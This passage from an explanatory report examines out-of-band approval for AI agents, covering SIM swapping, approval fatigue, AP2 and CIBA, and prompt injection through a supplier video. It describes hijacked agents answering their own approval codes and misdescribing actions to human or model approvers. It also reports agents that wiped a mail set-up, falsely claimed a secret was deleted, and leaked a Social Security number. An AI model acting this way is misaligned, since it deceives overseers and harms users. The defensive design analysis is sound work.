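The two channels may end on the same device. NIST accepts this provided the device doesn't leak information from one channel to the other without the user's participation. The European Commission's rules also let people make and approve a payment on one phone, but the payment provider must use separate secure environments within the phone and be able to detect whether anyone has altered the device or its software.

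NIST rules out email for out-of-band authentication because a criminal may need only a password to open a mailbox, and can intercept messages in transit or reroute them by tampering with the domain name system. In business email compromise, the criminal may already be reading the mailbox, so an emailed question about whether a request is genuine could go to the person who forged the request.

#### Hijacked phone numbers

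NIST still allows text messages and phone calls but classes the public telephone network as restricted. A service that uses it must offer alternatives and should look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. NIST's *Change Log* records that it has dropped its ban on internet phone numbers, so older summaries of the rules are out of date.

The warning about SIM cards refers to SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades or bribes a phone company to move the victim's number to a new card, and then receives the victim's calls and codes. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each of five US carriers. They then called the carriers, acting as an attacker who knew little about the customer, and got 39 of the 50 numbers moved. The study is several years old and covered only prepaid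 accounts, but it shows that the security of a code sent by text depends on the phone company's customer service.

In January 2024, an attacker took over the phone number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account, reset the account's password and falsely announced that the regulator had approved bitcoin funds. The commission said the attacker got the number through the phone company, not through the commission's own systems. This kind of takeover, known as SIM swapping, made up 10% of the FBI's top five cyber threats in 2025, according to CyberScoop.

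A hijacked phone number also defeats a call-back, because the clerk's call to the supplier's real number reaches the attacker. Recognising the supplier's voice is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. The same NIST change log lists a ban on using voice comparison to identify people.

#### Repeated requests

Many services once asked users to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phone. An attacker who has the password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the user gives in. This happened to Uber in September 2022. The company said the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password and then tried repeatedly to log in. The contractor rejected the requests at first but eventually accepted one.

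Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. An attacker who held the passwords of 1,000 employees could therefore expect to get into about ten accounts by sending each employee one request. Research on habituation, the weakening of people's response to something they see often, suggests that frequent harmless requests make users more likely to accept.

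One remedy was to show a code on both the login screen and the phone and ask the user to approve if they matched. NIST no longer accepts this method, because users may approve without comparing the codes. Choosing the code from a short list is not enough either, since the user could guess. The user now has to transfer the code from one device to the other by typing or scanning it. Someone who receives an unexpected request can't approve it by reflex, because the code is on the attacker's screen.

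The attacker can still phone the victim, pose as technical support and read the code out. In another version, the victim logs in to a fake website and types in the real code, which the attacker enters on the real website. NIST therefore states that out-of-band authentication is not phishing-resistant.

### What Google measured

The best-known measurements of these login checks come from *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, a study of Google accounts by Doerfler and colleagues (2019). When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The study examined how 14 kinds of challenge performed against more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that three of these challenges blocked, using figures Google published in 2019.

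| Method | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval request on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Questions that tested only what the user knew did much worse, and the weakest stopped 10% of the phishing attempts. A phisher can ask the victim the same question, whereas a bot with a stolen password can't access the victim's phone. The text-message figures drop from left to right because attackers further to the right put more effort into deceiving each person. These rates describe the attackers of 2019. Criminals can now buy kits that automatically pass on codes from a fake website, so the bulk phishing figures probably overstate how well text messages work today.

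A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone. The reply it gives at login is valid only for the website address that the browser is actually visiting, so a reply obtained by a fake site doesn't work on the real one, even if the user doesn't notice the site is fake. But the key doesn't protect the decision to pay. If a customer believes a scammer posing as a fraud investigator, they will log in to the bank's real website, use the key correctly and send the money.

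The checks also obstructed legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million users, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Google reported that 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it.

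## What must be verified when an agent acts

Login checks keep strangers out of an account, but an AI agent uses its owner's login with permission, so verification must cover each consequential action. According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects such an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows.

In out-of-band verification for an agent, software that the agent can't alter holds any tool call that would make a payment or delete or disclose something. The software sends the call's details over the confirming channel to an approver, who accepts or refuses on that channel. If the approver accepts, the software runs the call it held, not a new copy from the agent.

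Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines consent integrity as a match between the action a person approves and the action the system carries out. Weng adapted the idea from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the one the person signs. Consent integrity doesn't require that the person understand what they see or that the action rest on a true belief, so a system can have it and still pay a thief.

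### Source, intent and truth

A confirmation can verify three different things: who issued the instruction (source), whether the user wants the action (intent), and whether the fact behind the action is correct (truth).

Suppose a user asks an agent to watch a supplier's latest video and then pay the supplier's open invoice for €12,400. The video looks genuine. Near the end, the narrator announces that the company has changed banks, and a slide shows the new account number. The agent prepares a payment of €12,400 to that account.

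The user ordered the payment, but the account number came from the video. Software can track where each came from. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen that takes into account whether details such as the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction or from a web page. A similar screen could warn that the account number came from outside. But that warning alone wouldn't show that the number was fraudulent, because the user asked the agent to use the video, and genuine changes of bank also reach customers from outside.

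Intent is easier to verify. The user's phone shows the amount, the supplier's name and the new account number, and she approves. Nothing about the payment itself is hidden from her, and it is the one she wants to make.

Her approval doesn't settle whether the supplier owns the account. She would approve the payment whether the notice was genuine or forged. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the notice is forged, once she has said yes, are

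odds beforehand × P(yes | forged) ÷ P(yes | genuine)

If she approves forged notices as often as genuine ones, her approval doesn't change the odds that a notice is forged. If one notice in twenty is forged, one in twenty of the payments she approves will go to a criminal. If she also calls the supplier on a number already in her records, only about one in 1,800 of the notices that pass will be forged, assuming the illustrative call-back rates used earlier (95% of genuine notices confirmed and 1% of forged ones).

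Both checks are out-of-band, but the first goes to the user for confirmation and the second is a call to the supplier. For transactions above a set amount, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends that two people separately carry out the second kind of check.

Payment systems built for agents have the same gap. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the merchant signs the final checkout. The user's authorisations for the purchase and the payment both carry a digital fingerprint of that checkout, so nobody can use them for a different cart. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out that this protects the transaction only after signing. The signatures don't cover the product listings, tool results and messages between agents that shape the cart beforehand. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated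 attacks covering all eight threats they had rated as high risk. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had identified the same limit in an earlier version of AP2, whose cryptographic checks don't guarantee that the information behind an authorisation is trustworthy.

### Checks that answer a different question

#### A confirmation in the same chat

When an agent asks in its own chat whether to go ahead, the answer is evidence of the user's intent only if it comes from the user. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers probed agents that had email, chat and command-line access. One researcher asked an agent she didn't own to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, and eventually offered to reset the whole mail account. She approved, and approved again when the agent double-checked.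 The agent then wiped its mail set-up, which its owner had to reinstall, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on Discord, a chat service. Both agents refused at once. When challenged, they asked that account to confirm who was using it and took the reply as proof. The owner did still control the account, but an impostor would have given the same answer.

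#### A second model's review

When a second model reviews an agent's actions, it usually checks them against the user's intent. In Google's Chrome browser, the User Alignment Critic checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only a description of the action, not the web content. This prevents a malicious page from giving the critic instructions directly, but it also limits the information the critic can use. Paying the supplier serves the user's goal, so the critic would have little reason to object to the new account. Chrome is also designed to ask the user before a payment, but this too confirms only the user's intent.

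Reviewers of this kind can be good at recognising obviously dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. A payment of the right amount to what appears to be the right company has far fewer signs of danger for a classifier to detect.

A reviewer that reads the agent's account of an action may also believe it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one model tried to win another's approval and got it in 40% to 44% of transcripts containing a false claim, compared with 27% of those without one. The difference was large in one test environment (48% with a false claim, 16% without) and small in another (48% and 44%). Some of the persuading models lied far more often than others, so other differences between those models may explain part of the gap.

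#### A login code

A login code helps verify only the source, and only at login. It shows that whoever is logging in probably has the user's phone. The user in the example could log in with a code in the morning and have the agent pay the forged account from the same session in the afternoon. Asking for a code before each payment helps little unless the code is bound to that payment. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that changed the action after the user supplied a code succeeded every time.

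#### Provenance marks on media

A provenance mark is a signed record, attached to a picture or video, of who made or edited it. According to C2PA (2025), the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard, checking a mark shows whether the record is intact and whether its signer is on a trusted list, but not whether the record is true. Someone can also edit a file without updating its record, and a later signer can then vouch for the edited file with a new credential. For example, a production agency might in good faith sign the supplier's video after a criminal had replaced the slide that shows the account number. The mark would pass every check, and the payment would still go to the criminal.

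### Requiring evidence for what an agent perceives

An agent that pays the forged account has accepted a false fact rather than obeyed a hidden command. The proposal *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, May 2026) treats this as a separate route to harm. Outside material can lead an agent to believe that a condition for acting is met, for instance that a page belongs to the user's bank. A filter that looks for instructions will not catch this because there are none to find. The same harm can occur without an attacker if the model misreads an invoice.

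Their remedy is to let the model propose actions but never count its statements as evidence for them. Each kind of action has a list of conditions. Before the agent sends an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the text must match what the user intended, and any attachment must be permitted. Ordinary programs look for evidence of these conditions in the page's HTML, in the text visible in the screenshot, and in the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. They record each finding in a certificate, along with its source and how far to trust that source. Fixed rules then allow the action, block it, or require confirmation if the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible.

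The chance that an unsupported claim gets an action allowed is then at most

δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

where δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a condition that matters, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the rules, and ε_p is the chance that the programs wrongly certify condition p. The last term adds up these chances over all the conditions that lack support. The formula doesn't make any of the terms small, but it tells a developer what to measure.

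| Test | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Six existing benchmarks, all certificates assumed correct | 0 of 4,805 | 100% |
| Whole system, tasks made for the study | 0 of 140 | 60 of 60 |
| Live browser | 0 of 85 | 30 of 35 |
| Attacks on the evidence programs, before fixes | 15% of 1,500 | not tested |
| Attacks on the evidence programs, after fixes | 0 of 1,700 | not tested |

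The benchmark tests only the logic of the rules, because it assumes perfect evidence. It still allows a comparison with warning the model in its instructions, which let through 51% of injected commands and 86% of false-fact cases. The whole-system and browser tests gathered real evidence from pages and images, but their samples were so small that the true failure rates could be as high as 2.7% and 4.3%, respectively, at the 95% confidence level. The five harmless browser tasks that didn't complete were waiting for the user to confirm an unfamiliar address.

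When the system consulted only one kind of evidence instead of several, 40% of the false-fact attacks got through. Zhang, Zheng and Yang got the zero in the last row after making four fixes in response to attacks of the same kinds. Without the fix for look-alike characters in images, all 100 attacks using such characters succeeded. The researchers don't claim that the system would resist new attack methods.

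Writing the lists of conditions is another weak point. Experts specified 50 conditions for 12 new tools, and GPT-5.4 produced 46% of them unaided. Further testing and expert review supplied the missing conditions, taking less than a minute of expert time per tool.

The study also tested GPT-5.4 as a reviewer of proposed actions. With plain instructions it let 99% of unsafe actions through, and the best of four improved versions still let 79% through while completing only 71% of harmless tasks. Both blocked far less than the 89% Anthropic reported, but the tasks were different and the reviewer's set-up clearly matters. Another GPT-5.4 reviewer, modelled on Progent, blocked all 40 standard unsafe actions but allowed 7 of 30 that were designed to look plausible. Those seven included four of the six cases in which the user's own request named a convincing but untrusted website, such as a false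 billing site. The fixed rules blocked all 30 because they compared the address with a list kept outside the page.

In the supplier example, a text-recognition program could certify that the slide shows the account number. The certificate would record that the number appears in untrusted material, not that it is correct. A rule allowing payments only to approved accounts would block this payment, but it would also block a legitimate payment after the supplier changed banks. Someone would still have to call the supplier before approving the new account. Zhang, Zheng and Yang tested screens, web pages and documents but not audio, so an account number that the narrator only reads aloud would need another kind of evidence program.

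### The argument in five premises

The argument that out-of-band verification makes agents secure has five premises:

1. The confirming channel is independent, so neither the agent nor anyone who has hijacked it can give the approver's answer.
2. Every consequential action stops and waits for that answer.
3. The approver sees the real action.
4. The approval is bound to that action and works for no other.
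5. The approver refuses harmful actions.

If all five hold, a harmful consequential action can't go through, even if an injection has taken over the agent completely. The action has to wait, only the approver can release it, and the approver sees what it is and refuses. An approval for something else won't release it.

The argument depends on every premise. Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar argument with Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols. Tamarin proved that no action in their design runs without the person's prior approval, under three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted details instead of the agent's explanation, nobody else can register a phone in the person's name, and the page that displays the action shows it accurately. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

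The consequences depend on which premise fails. Suppose an injection has taken over the agent that handles the supplier's invoice. If the confirming channel is not independent, the agent can approve its own payment without anyone looking at the display, so an accurate display doesn't help. The records may also show that the user approved the payment, which would make it harder to dispute.

An attacker can use any consequential action that doesn't require approval. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit the company's supplier list without approval because an edit moves no money. If the attacker gets it to replace a supplier's account number, a rule that requires approval only for new payees will let the later payment through.

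An approver who sees only the agent's description may read "pay the supplier's invoice", which is accurate but leaves out the account number. Irshad and colleagues warn that today's confirmations take their wording from the model or from labels on the page, and an attacker may have influenced either.

If an approval isn't bound to the payment's details, the user can approve a payment to the supplier's old account and the agent can use that approval to pay the new one. An approval for a whole session allows this substitution by design. AP2 has an intermediate option for users who are away, in which they sign limits in advance and the agent signs individual purchases within them. The limits cap the loss, but a harmful purchase within them can still go through.

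Finally, the approver may accept a harmful action, sometimes without reading the request. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. But the user in the supplier example could read every digit and still approve, because the confirming channel gives her no information about who owns the account.

An attack can succeed only if at least one of the five premises fails, so its chance of success is at most the sum of their chances of failure. If four premises each fail 0.1% of the time and the approver wrongly accepts half of all harmful requests, that limit is 50.4%. Making the channel or the binding more secure would hardly lower the limit.

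### Harms with no action to approve

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion covers only consequential actions. Irshad and colleagues aim to protect irreversible steps such as sending, paying, posting and deleting. Weng leaves non-consequential harm to other defences.

Suppose the user asks only for a summary of the supplier's video. The agent reports the new account number as fact, and the next day she makes the payment herself through her bank. The agent has taken no action that anyone could have stopped. A summary can also mislead by omitting something, such as a safety warning in the video, in which case the user sees nothing unusual on the screen.

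Malicious content can also do harm by changing what an agent recommends. Aviv and colleagues cite earlier work in which such content changed how a shopping agent ranked products, even though the protocol required signed authorisations. The user may then knowingly approve a purchase she would not have chosen from an unaltered ranking.

False reports of success are another example. The agent that wiped its mail set-up said the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email. Someone who believed the report would have had no reason to look for the email and delete it properly.

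An agent can cause harm through an ordinary reply. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that refused when a stranger asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and bank details. A designer could require approval for every reply to an outsider, but the approver would then have to review each message. In other cases, agents turned short requests into background processes with no end point, which kept using computing resources even though no single step looked dangerous.

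To guard against a false summary, the user needs a rule for checking the information rather than the agent's actions. If she always calls a supplier before accepting new bank details, the rule protects her whether the agent prepares the payment or she makes it herself.

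## Keeping the confirming channel out of the agent's reach

People give an agent access to their mail, messages and screen so it can work for them, and banks contact customers through the same channels. If the agent that pays a supplier's invoice can also answer the bank's approval request, the first of the five premises fails.

Suppose a user would wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests, and 30% of hijacked agents can answer the request themselves. The share of harmful requests that get through is

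0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%

A careful approver can't make up for a channel the agent can reach. With the two starting figures, which are only illustrative, 30% would still get through even if the user never made a mistake.

### How an agent can answer for its user

Suppose the agent can read and send the user's mail, and an injection makes it start a payment of €12,400. The bank emails the user a six-digit code. The agent opens the email, enters the code on the bank's page and deletes the message. The bank's records show that the correct code was entered in time, but the user never saw the email or the payment.

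Text messages have the same weakness if the user's phone syncs them to the laptop where the agent works. An agent that operates the phone itself, as the assistant on the Doubao phone does, might tap "approve" in the banking app unless the app also requires a fingerprint.

An agent with access to the user's mail can undermine even a channel it can't reach directly. Many services let customers reset a password or register a new phone through an emailed link. A hijacked agent could use such a link to register the attacker's phone, which would then receive the approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues' proof depends on the assumption that nobody else can register a phone in the user's name, and with many services that assumption holds only if the mailbox is secure.

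A voice assistant that asks for a spoken "yes" has the same weakness if the user is playing the supplier's video aloud, because the soundtrack could include a "yes" that the assistant mistakes for the user's.

A second screen, such as the user's phone, can help by showing the payment with a random six-digit code for her to read aloud. A recording made earlier has a one-in-a-million chance of containing that code. But the assistant also receives the code, so software outside the model has to check it and accept it only for that payment. Having her press a button on the phone is simpler, because then audio can't approve the payment.

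Even an agent with no access to the confirming channel can ask the user to type the bank's code into the chat, much as a phishing site would. The safest designs therefore send the user's answer straight from their device to the software that is holding the payment.

### Conditions for independence

A channel is independent of an agent only if the agent can't read it, write to it, draw over it or answer on it. An agent that can read the channel could see the codes sent over it. One that can write to the channel could change the question, and one that can draw on the screen could cover the real request with a false one.

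The contact details must also come from records made before the request. This extends the call-back rule to phones and security keys. A hijacked agent must not be able to choose where the confirmation question goes, and changing those records must require as much proof as making a payment.

Finally, the agent must not hold the approving credential or be able to use it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the company behind an agent, if it signs on its users' behalf, to ensure that the agent can neither access the signing key nor use it without the approval screen. An agent that can call the signing program at will is as dangerous as one with its own copy of the key, even if it never sees the key.

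An agent that can sign with a cryptocurrency account's private key controls the account's assets, and nobody can reverse its transactions once they are final. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works on connecting agents to blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. The systems range from agents that only read the ledger to agents that sign transactions on their own. Between these are agents that prepare a transaction for someone else to sign, which is the arrangement that out-of-band verification needs. Some systems also split the signing power among several parties, so that compromising one of them is not enough to authorize a transaction.

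### Ranking the channels

The table ranks six channels from weakest to strongest for an agent that runs on a laptop, uses its browser and can read the user's mail. The ranking is a judgement based on the three conditions, because nobody has tested all six against the same agents.

| Channel | How a hijacked agent could defeat it | When it is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat window | Write the question, and perhaps the answer | Never, if the agent runs the chat |
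| Email | Read the code or follow the approval link | Only if the agent has no access to the mailbox |
| Text message | Read messages synced to the laptop | If messages stay on the phone and nobody has hijacked the number |
| Browser interface outside the page | Click the button, if it controls the whole screen | If the agent can act only inside web pages |
| App on a separate phone | Tap the button through screen mirroring, or register another phone | If the agent can't operate the phone or change which phone is registered |
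| Separate hardware device | Persuade the user to approve | If the device requires a physical press and the agent can't replace it |

A confirmation prompt is safer in the browser's own interface than in a web page, because a page can't normally draw there. Operating systems have long used the same idea. Programs could steal passwords by imitating the Windows login screen, so Windows NT had users bring up the real one with Ctrl-Alt-Del, which other programs could not intercept. A protected interface guards against imitations by other software, but it does less against an agent that controls the mouse. VPI-Bench's computer-use agents could act anywhere on the computer, so they could have clicked a confirmation button in the browser.

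If the agent runs on the phone, a phone app ranks below a prompt on a laptop that the agent can't reach, unless the app needs a fingerprint or the phone keeps the agent out of approval screens. NIST defines an out-of-band authenticator as a device that the user possesses and controls. When a hijacked agent is operating her phone, the user still possesses it but no longer has sole control of it.

Taking access away from the agent may be easier than giving every user a hardware device. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. An agent that compares suppliers' prices in this mode can't open the user's mailbox to collect a code. An agent that reads and answers the user's mail does need that access, so anyone who delegates that job should stop using email to approve payments.

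### Approval on a separate device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard finalized in September 2021, describes how software can ask for approval on a device other than the one making the request. It extends OpenID Connect, a widely used system that lets one service rely on another to identify a user.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) separates the device on which someone uses a service from the device on which they approve the request. The user doesn't have to control the first device, which might be a bank teller's device or a petrol pump. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a version of the standard for financial services, gives the similar example of authorising a payment at a shop or fuel station. This model suits an agent that may have been hijacked, since the user can't count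 on controlling it either.

CIBA calls the software requesting approval the client, and the service that knows the user the OpenID provider. In the supplier example, the client would be payment software outside the model, and the provider might be the user's bank. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request directly to the provider, not through the user's browser. It proves its own identity and gives one hint about whom to ask, such as an account number or a token from an earlier login. It can add a short message for the user and suggest how long the request should stay valid.
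2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a long random identifier and an expiry time.
3. The provider chooses a way to reach the user, usually her smartphone. It authenticates her there and asks for her decision.
4. The client learns the result in one of three ways, fixed when it registered with the provider. It can keep asking (poll), wait for a notice and then collect the result (ping), or have the provider deliver the result (push).
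5. If the user approved, the client receives an access token, a credential that lets it use the service. If she refused, it receives a denial. If she didn't answer in time, it has to start again with a new request.

The user's answer goes from her phone to the provider, so an agent on her laptop can't supply it. She also doesn't enter a password or fingerprint on the laptop. The exchange meets all three conditions if the provider selects her phone from its own earlier records and the agent can't operate that phone.

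#### What CIBA leaves to the designer

An agent that acts as the client can write the message shown to the user. Fernandez and colleagues intend this message mainly to link the two devices, and give the example of a five-character code that the user can compare on both screens. Matching codes show that the request came from the agent's session, but not what the agent is asking for. The message must also be short, so it is poorly suited to describing a payment. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, builds on a companion standard called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a client describe the requested permission in structured fields. Software outside the model could fill those fields from the payment it is holding.

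The hint about whom to ask needs checking as well. If a hijacked agent could name an accomplice instead of the user, the accomplice could approve the payment on a genuine phone. The resulting token would normally give access only to the accomplice's account, but payment software that waited for any valid approval might accept it and move the user's money. The software has to check that the identity returned by the provider belongs to the person entitled to approve this payment.

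CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted requests that works badly with agents. The provider can require a "user code", a secret other than the user's password, before it sends anything to her phone. The client must ask her for the code each time and must not store it. This prevents a stranger who knows only her phone number from flooding her with requests. But if she types the code into an agent's chat, the agent has it, and a hijacked agent may store it anyway. She would also have to be present to type it, which makes the code impractical for an agent meant to work while she is away.

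Even if the user approves a payment on a separate phone, an agent that holds the resulting access token could act again without approval. Fernandez and colleagues also let the provider issue a refresh token, which a client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the agent held both, one approval could cover many later actions. The software outside the model should therefore keep the tokens, use them only for the one payment the user approved, and never pass them to the agent.

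#### Use with AI agents

CIBA does not mention AI agents, and work on adapting identity standards to them is at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum points out that OpenID Connect and similar systems assume predictable software and a single identity, either a person or a machine. An agent acts for a person but may do something that person never asked for.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, take different approaches. IETF's *A2A-Auth* (2026), from February, explains how to apply existing authorisation standards to agents and find the gaps. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), from August, proposes a new protocol on the grounds that agents discover services as they work and need authorisation decisions long after the user started them. CIBA was built for something close to that second need, since its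 client can request a decision at any time, even when the user isn't at the keyboard. It's less suited to an agent that needs twenty decisions an hour, because each request interrupts the user.

### Signed purchase mandates

Agent payment protocols instead let the agent carry the user's approval but make it hard for the agent to forge or alter. AP2 calls the signed approval a mandate, and uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment.

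AP2's security assumptions are as pessimistic as those of Kodathala and colleagues. Its documentation assumes that injection can't feasibly be prevented and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires the approval screen, which it calls the trusted surface, to run on ordinary fixed code with no language model.

When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the resulting checkout. The agent drafts the purchase and payment mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which shows them to the user, authenticates her (by fingerprint, for example), signs them and returns them to the agent. The agent sends the payment mandate to the provider of the payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, and receives a payment token. It gives this token and the purchase mandate to the merchant, which checks the mandate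 against the current basket. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token was meant for this purchase.

Unlike in CIBA, the approval passes through the agent. This is acceptable because any change to a mandate would invalidate its signature. The agent could fail to deliver the mandate, but that would only prevent the purchase. But the signing key and the screen that controls it must stay out of the agent's reach.

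How far the confirming channel is out of the agent's reach depends on who runs the trusted surface. AP2 allows this surface to be a wallet or bank app, a phone's operating system, a browser, or a fixed part of the shopping agent's own app. The last option is the easiest to build and the least independent, because one company writes both the agent and the screen meant to restrain it. Merchants would also have to decide whether to trust each of these companies. With a credential from a separate issuer, merchants can rely on the issuer instead, and the user can authorise many different agents.

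#### Approvals signed in advance

An AP2 user might sign limits in advance that authorise an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The limits can cover the merchant, the items, the amount, the payment method and the date. The signed limits form an "open" mandate, which also specifies the agent's public key, so a thief who copied it could not use it without the agent's private key. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a "closed" mandate for that specific purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the limits and must reject it if there is a limit they don't recognise.

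At the moment of purchase, then, the agent holds the approving credential. A hijacked agent doesn't need to steal anything, because it is authorised to sign. AP2 acknowledges that an injection may lead the agent to choose badly, and relies on the limits to contain the damage.

A hijacked agent could also exceed the spending limit by signing several purchases before the first receipt came back. Five purchases at $99 would spend $495 on a mandate meant for one pair of shoes. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to sign overlapping purchases, but a hijacked agent might not obey. The documentation suggests having fixed code check each mandate before signing it, which would work if the agent couldn't bypass that code. Payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Limits on total spending under a reusable mandate also depend on someone keeping track of earlier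 purchases.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses a similar chain of signatures and suggests a lifetime for each link. A credential tied to a key on the user's device lasts about a year. If the user confirms the exact purchase, her approval lasts about 15 minutes. If she only sets limits, her approval lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on each purchase lasts about five minutes.

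Those 30 days give an attacker time. If the user signs limits on the first of the month and the agent processes a malicious video on the twentieth, her approval is still valid, even though she gave it before the video's instruction took control of the agent. A short expiry helps, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the job.

Verifiable Intent also enforces some limits more strictly than others. Software can check the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational. In Mastercard's example, a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. A hijacked agent couldn't send the money to another shop, but it could pick a racket the user would never have chosen. A separate IETF draft notes that these limits describe the transaction and not the conditions at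 the time, such as whether the account holds enough money, and proposes a new kind of limit for those conditions.

Bringing the user back to approve a purchase gives some protection. Under AP2, a merchant that can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits can return an error and ask for her direct approval. A bank can also require its own check on a trusted screen. But an attacker who stays well within the limits may trigger neither check.

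Signing in advance suits repeated purchases of known goods from known sellers, where the worst outcome is an unwanted delivery. It is much riskier for the supplier's invoice. If the user specifies the supplier in the mandate but leaves the agent to find the account number, the agent can take that number from the video. Specifying the account number in the mandate as well would prevent this.

### Status and official rules in 2026

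Neither payment scheme is a finished industry standard. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and said more than 60 companies supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 is currently at version 0.2. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, is a version 0.1 draft. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* lists IBM, Fiserv and Checkout.com among the companies that committed to support it.

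In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passwordless login standards, took both schemes as starting points for common specifications. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how a user's authorisation is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent provides the means of proving it. The group still has to evaluate both schemes, so the final specifications may differ from the current drafts.

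Support from large companies is also a poor measure of how widely AP2 is used. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026. Those transactions show that agents have begun to make real payments, but they are little evidence of how many merchants or banks check signed mandates.

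The Frontier Model Forum recommends requiring confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions and setting limits outside the agent's reasoning that no injected text can override. This advice comes from AI developers and has no legal force. The official rules most relevant to these channels, NIST's login guidelines and the EU's payment regulation, deal with people proving their identity or approving a payment. They only partly apply to an agent acting under its user's login.

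Advance mandates are especially hard to reconcile with the EU's rules, because dynamic linking ties each approval code to a specific amount and payee, while a mandate for any pair of shoes under $100 sets only a maximum price. Mastercard doesn't claim that Verifiable Intent complies with EU payment law. The specification also doesn't cover key management, so each company that adopts it has to work out how to keep the user's key away from the agent.

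## Showing the approver the real action

A hijacked agent that can't control the user's phone may still write the approval request that appears on it. If the request leaves out the account number, the user can unknowingly approve a payment to a criminal even though the channel is secure.

Weng reports that researchers have forged the approval dialogs of coding agents, and that the vendors they notified considered this outside their threat model.

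### When the agent describes its own action

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the protection from an approval step depends on who writes the text the approver sees. They took 609 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo and had a compromised agent describe the attacker's action as the one the user wanted. The approver was a program that compared the text it saw with the user's task and refused any mismatch. Attacks succeeded in 54% of the pairs when the agent wrote the text on a separate approval screen, and in 3% when software outside the agent wrote it from the tool call itself. The attacks in that 3% all used actions that the system allowed without asking for approval. In both versions the approval covered one exact tool call, so the difference came from the text.

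The program was a better approver than any person. A second program, which treated the agent's explanation as true whenever the screen included one, approved 54% of attacks even on the trustworthy screen. Removing the explanation cut that to 5%. Designers who keep the explanation should at least set it apart and label it as unverified.

The researchers also asked 15 language models to act as approvers, since some products already use models for this. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given the trustworthy screen. In one case, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss, as asked, but also copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when the screen listed both recipients.

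The fuller screen also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. In most of these refusals, the models objected to dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Still, approvers who see more detail will question more requests. No people took part in any of these tests.

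### What you see is what you sign

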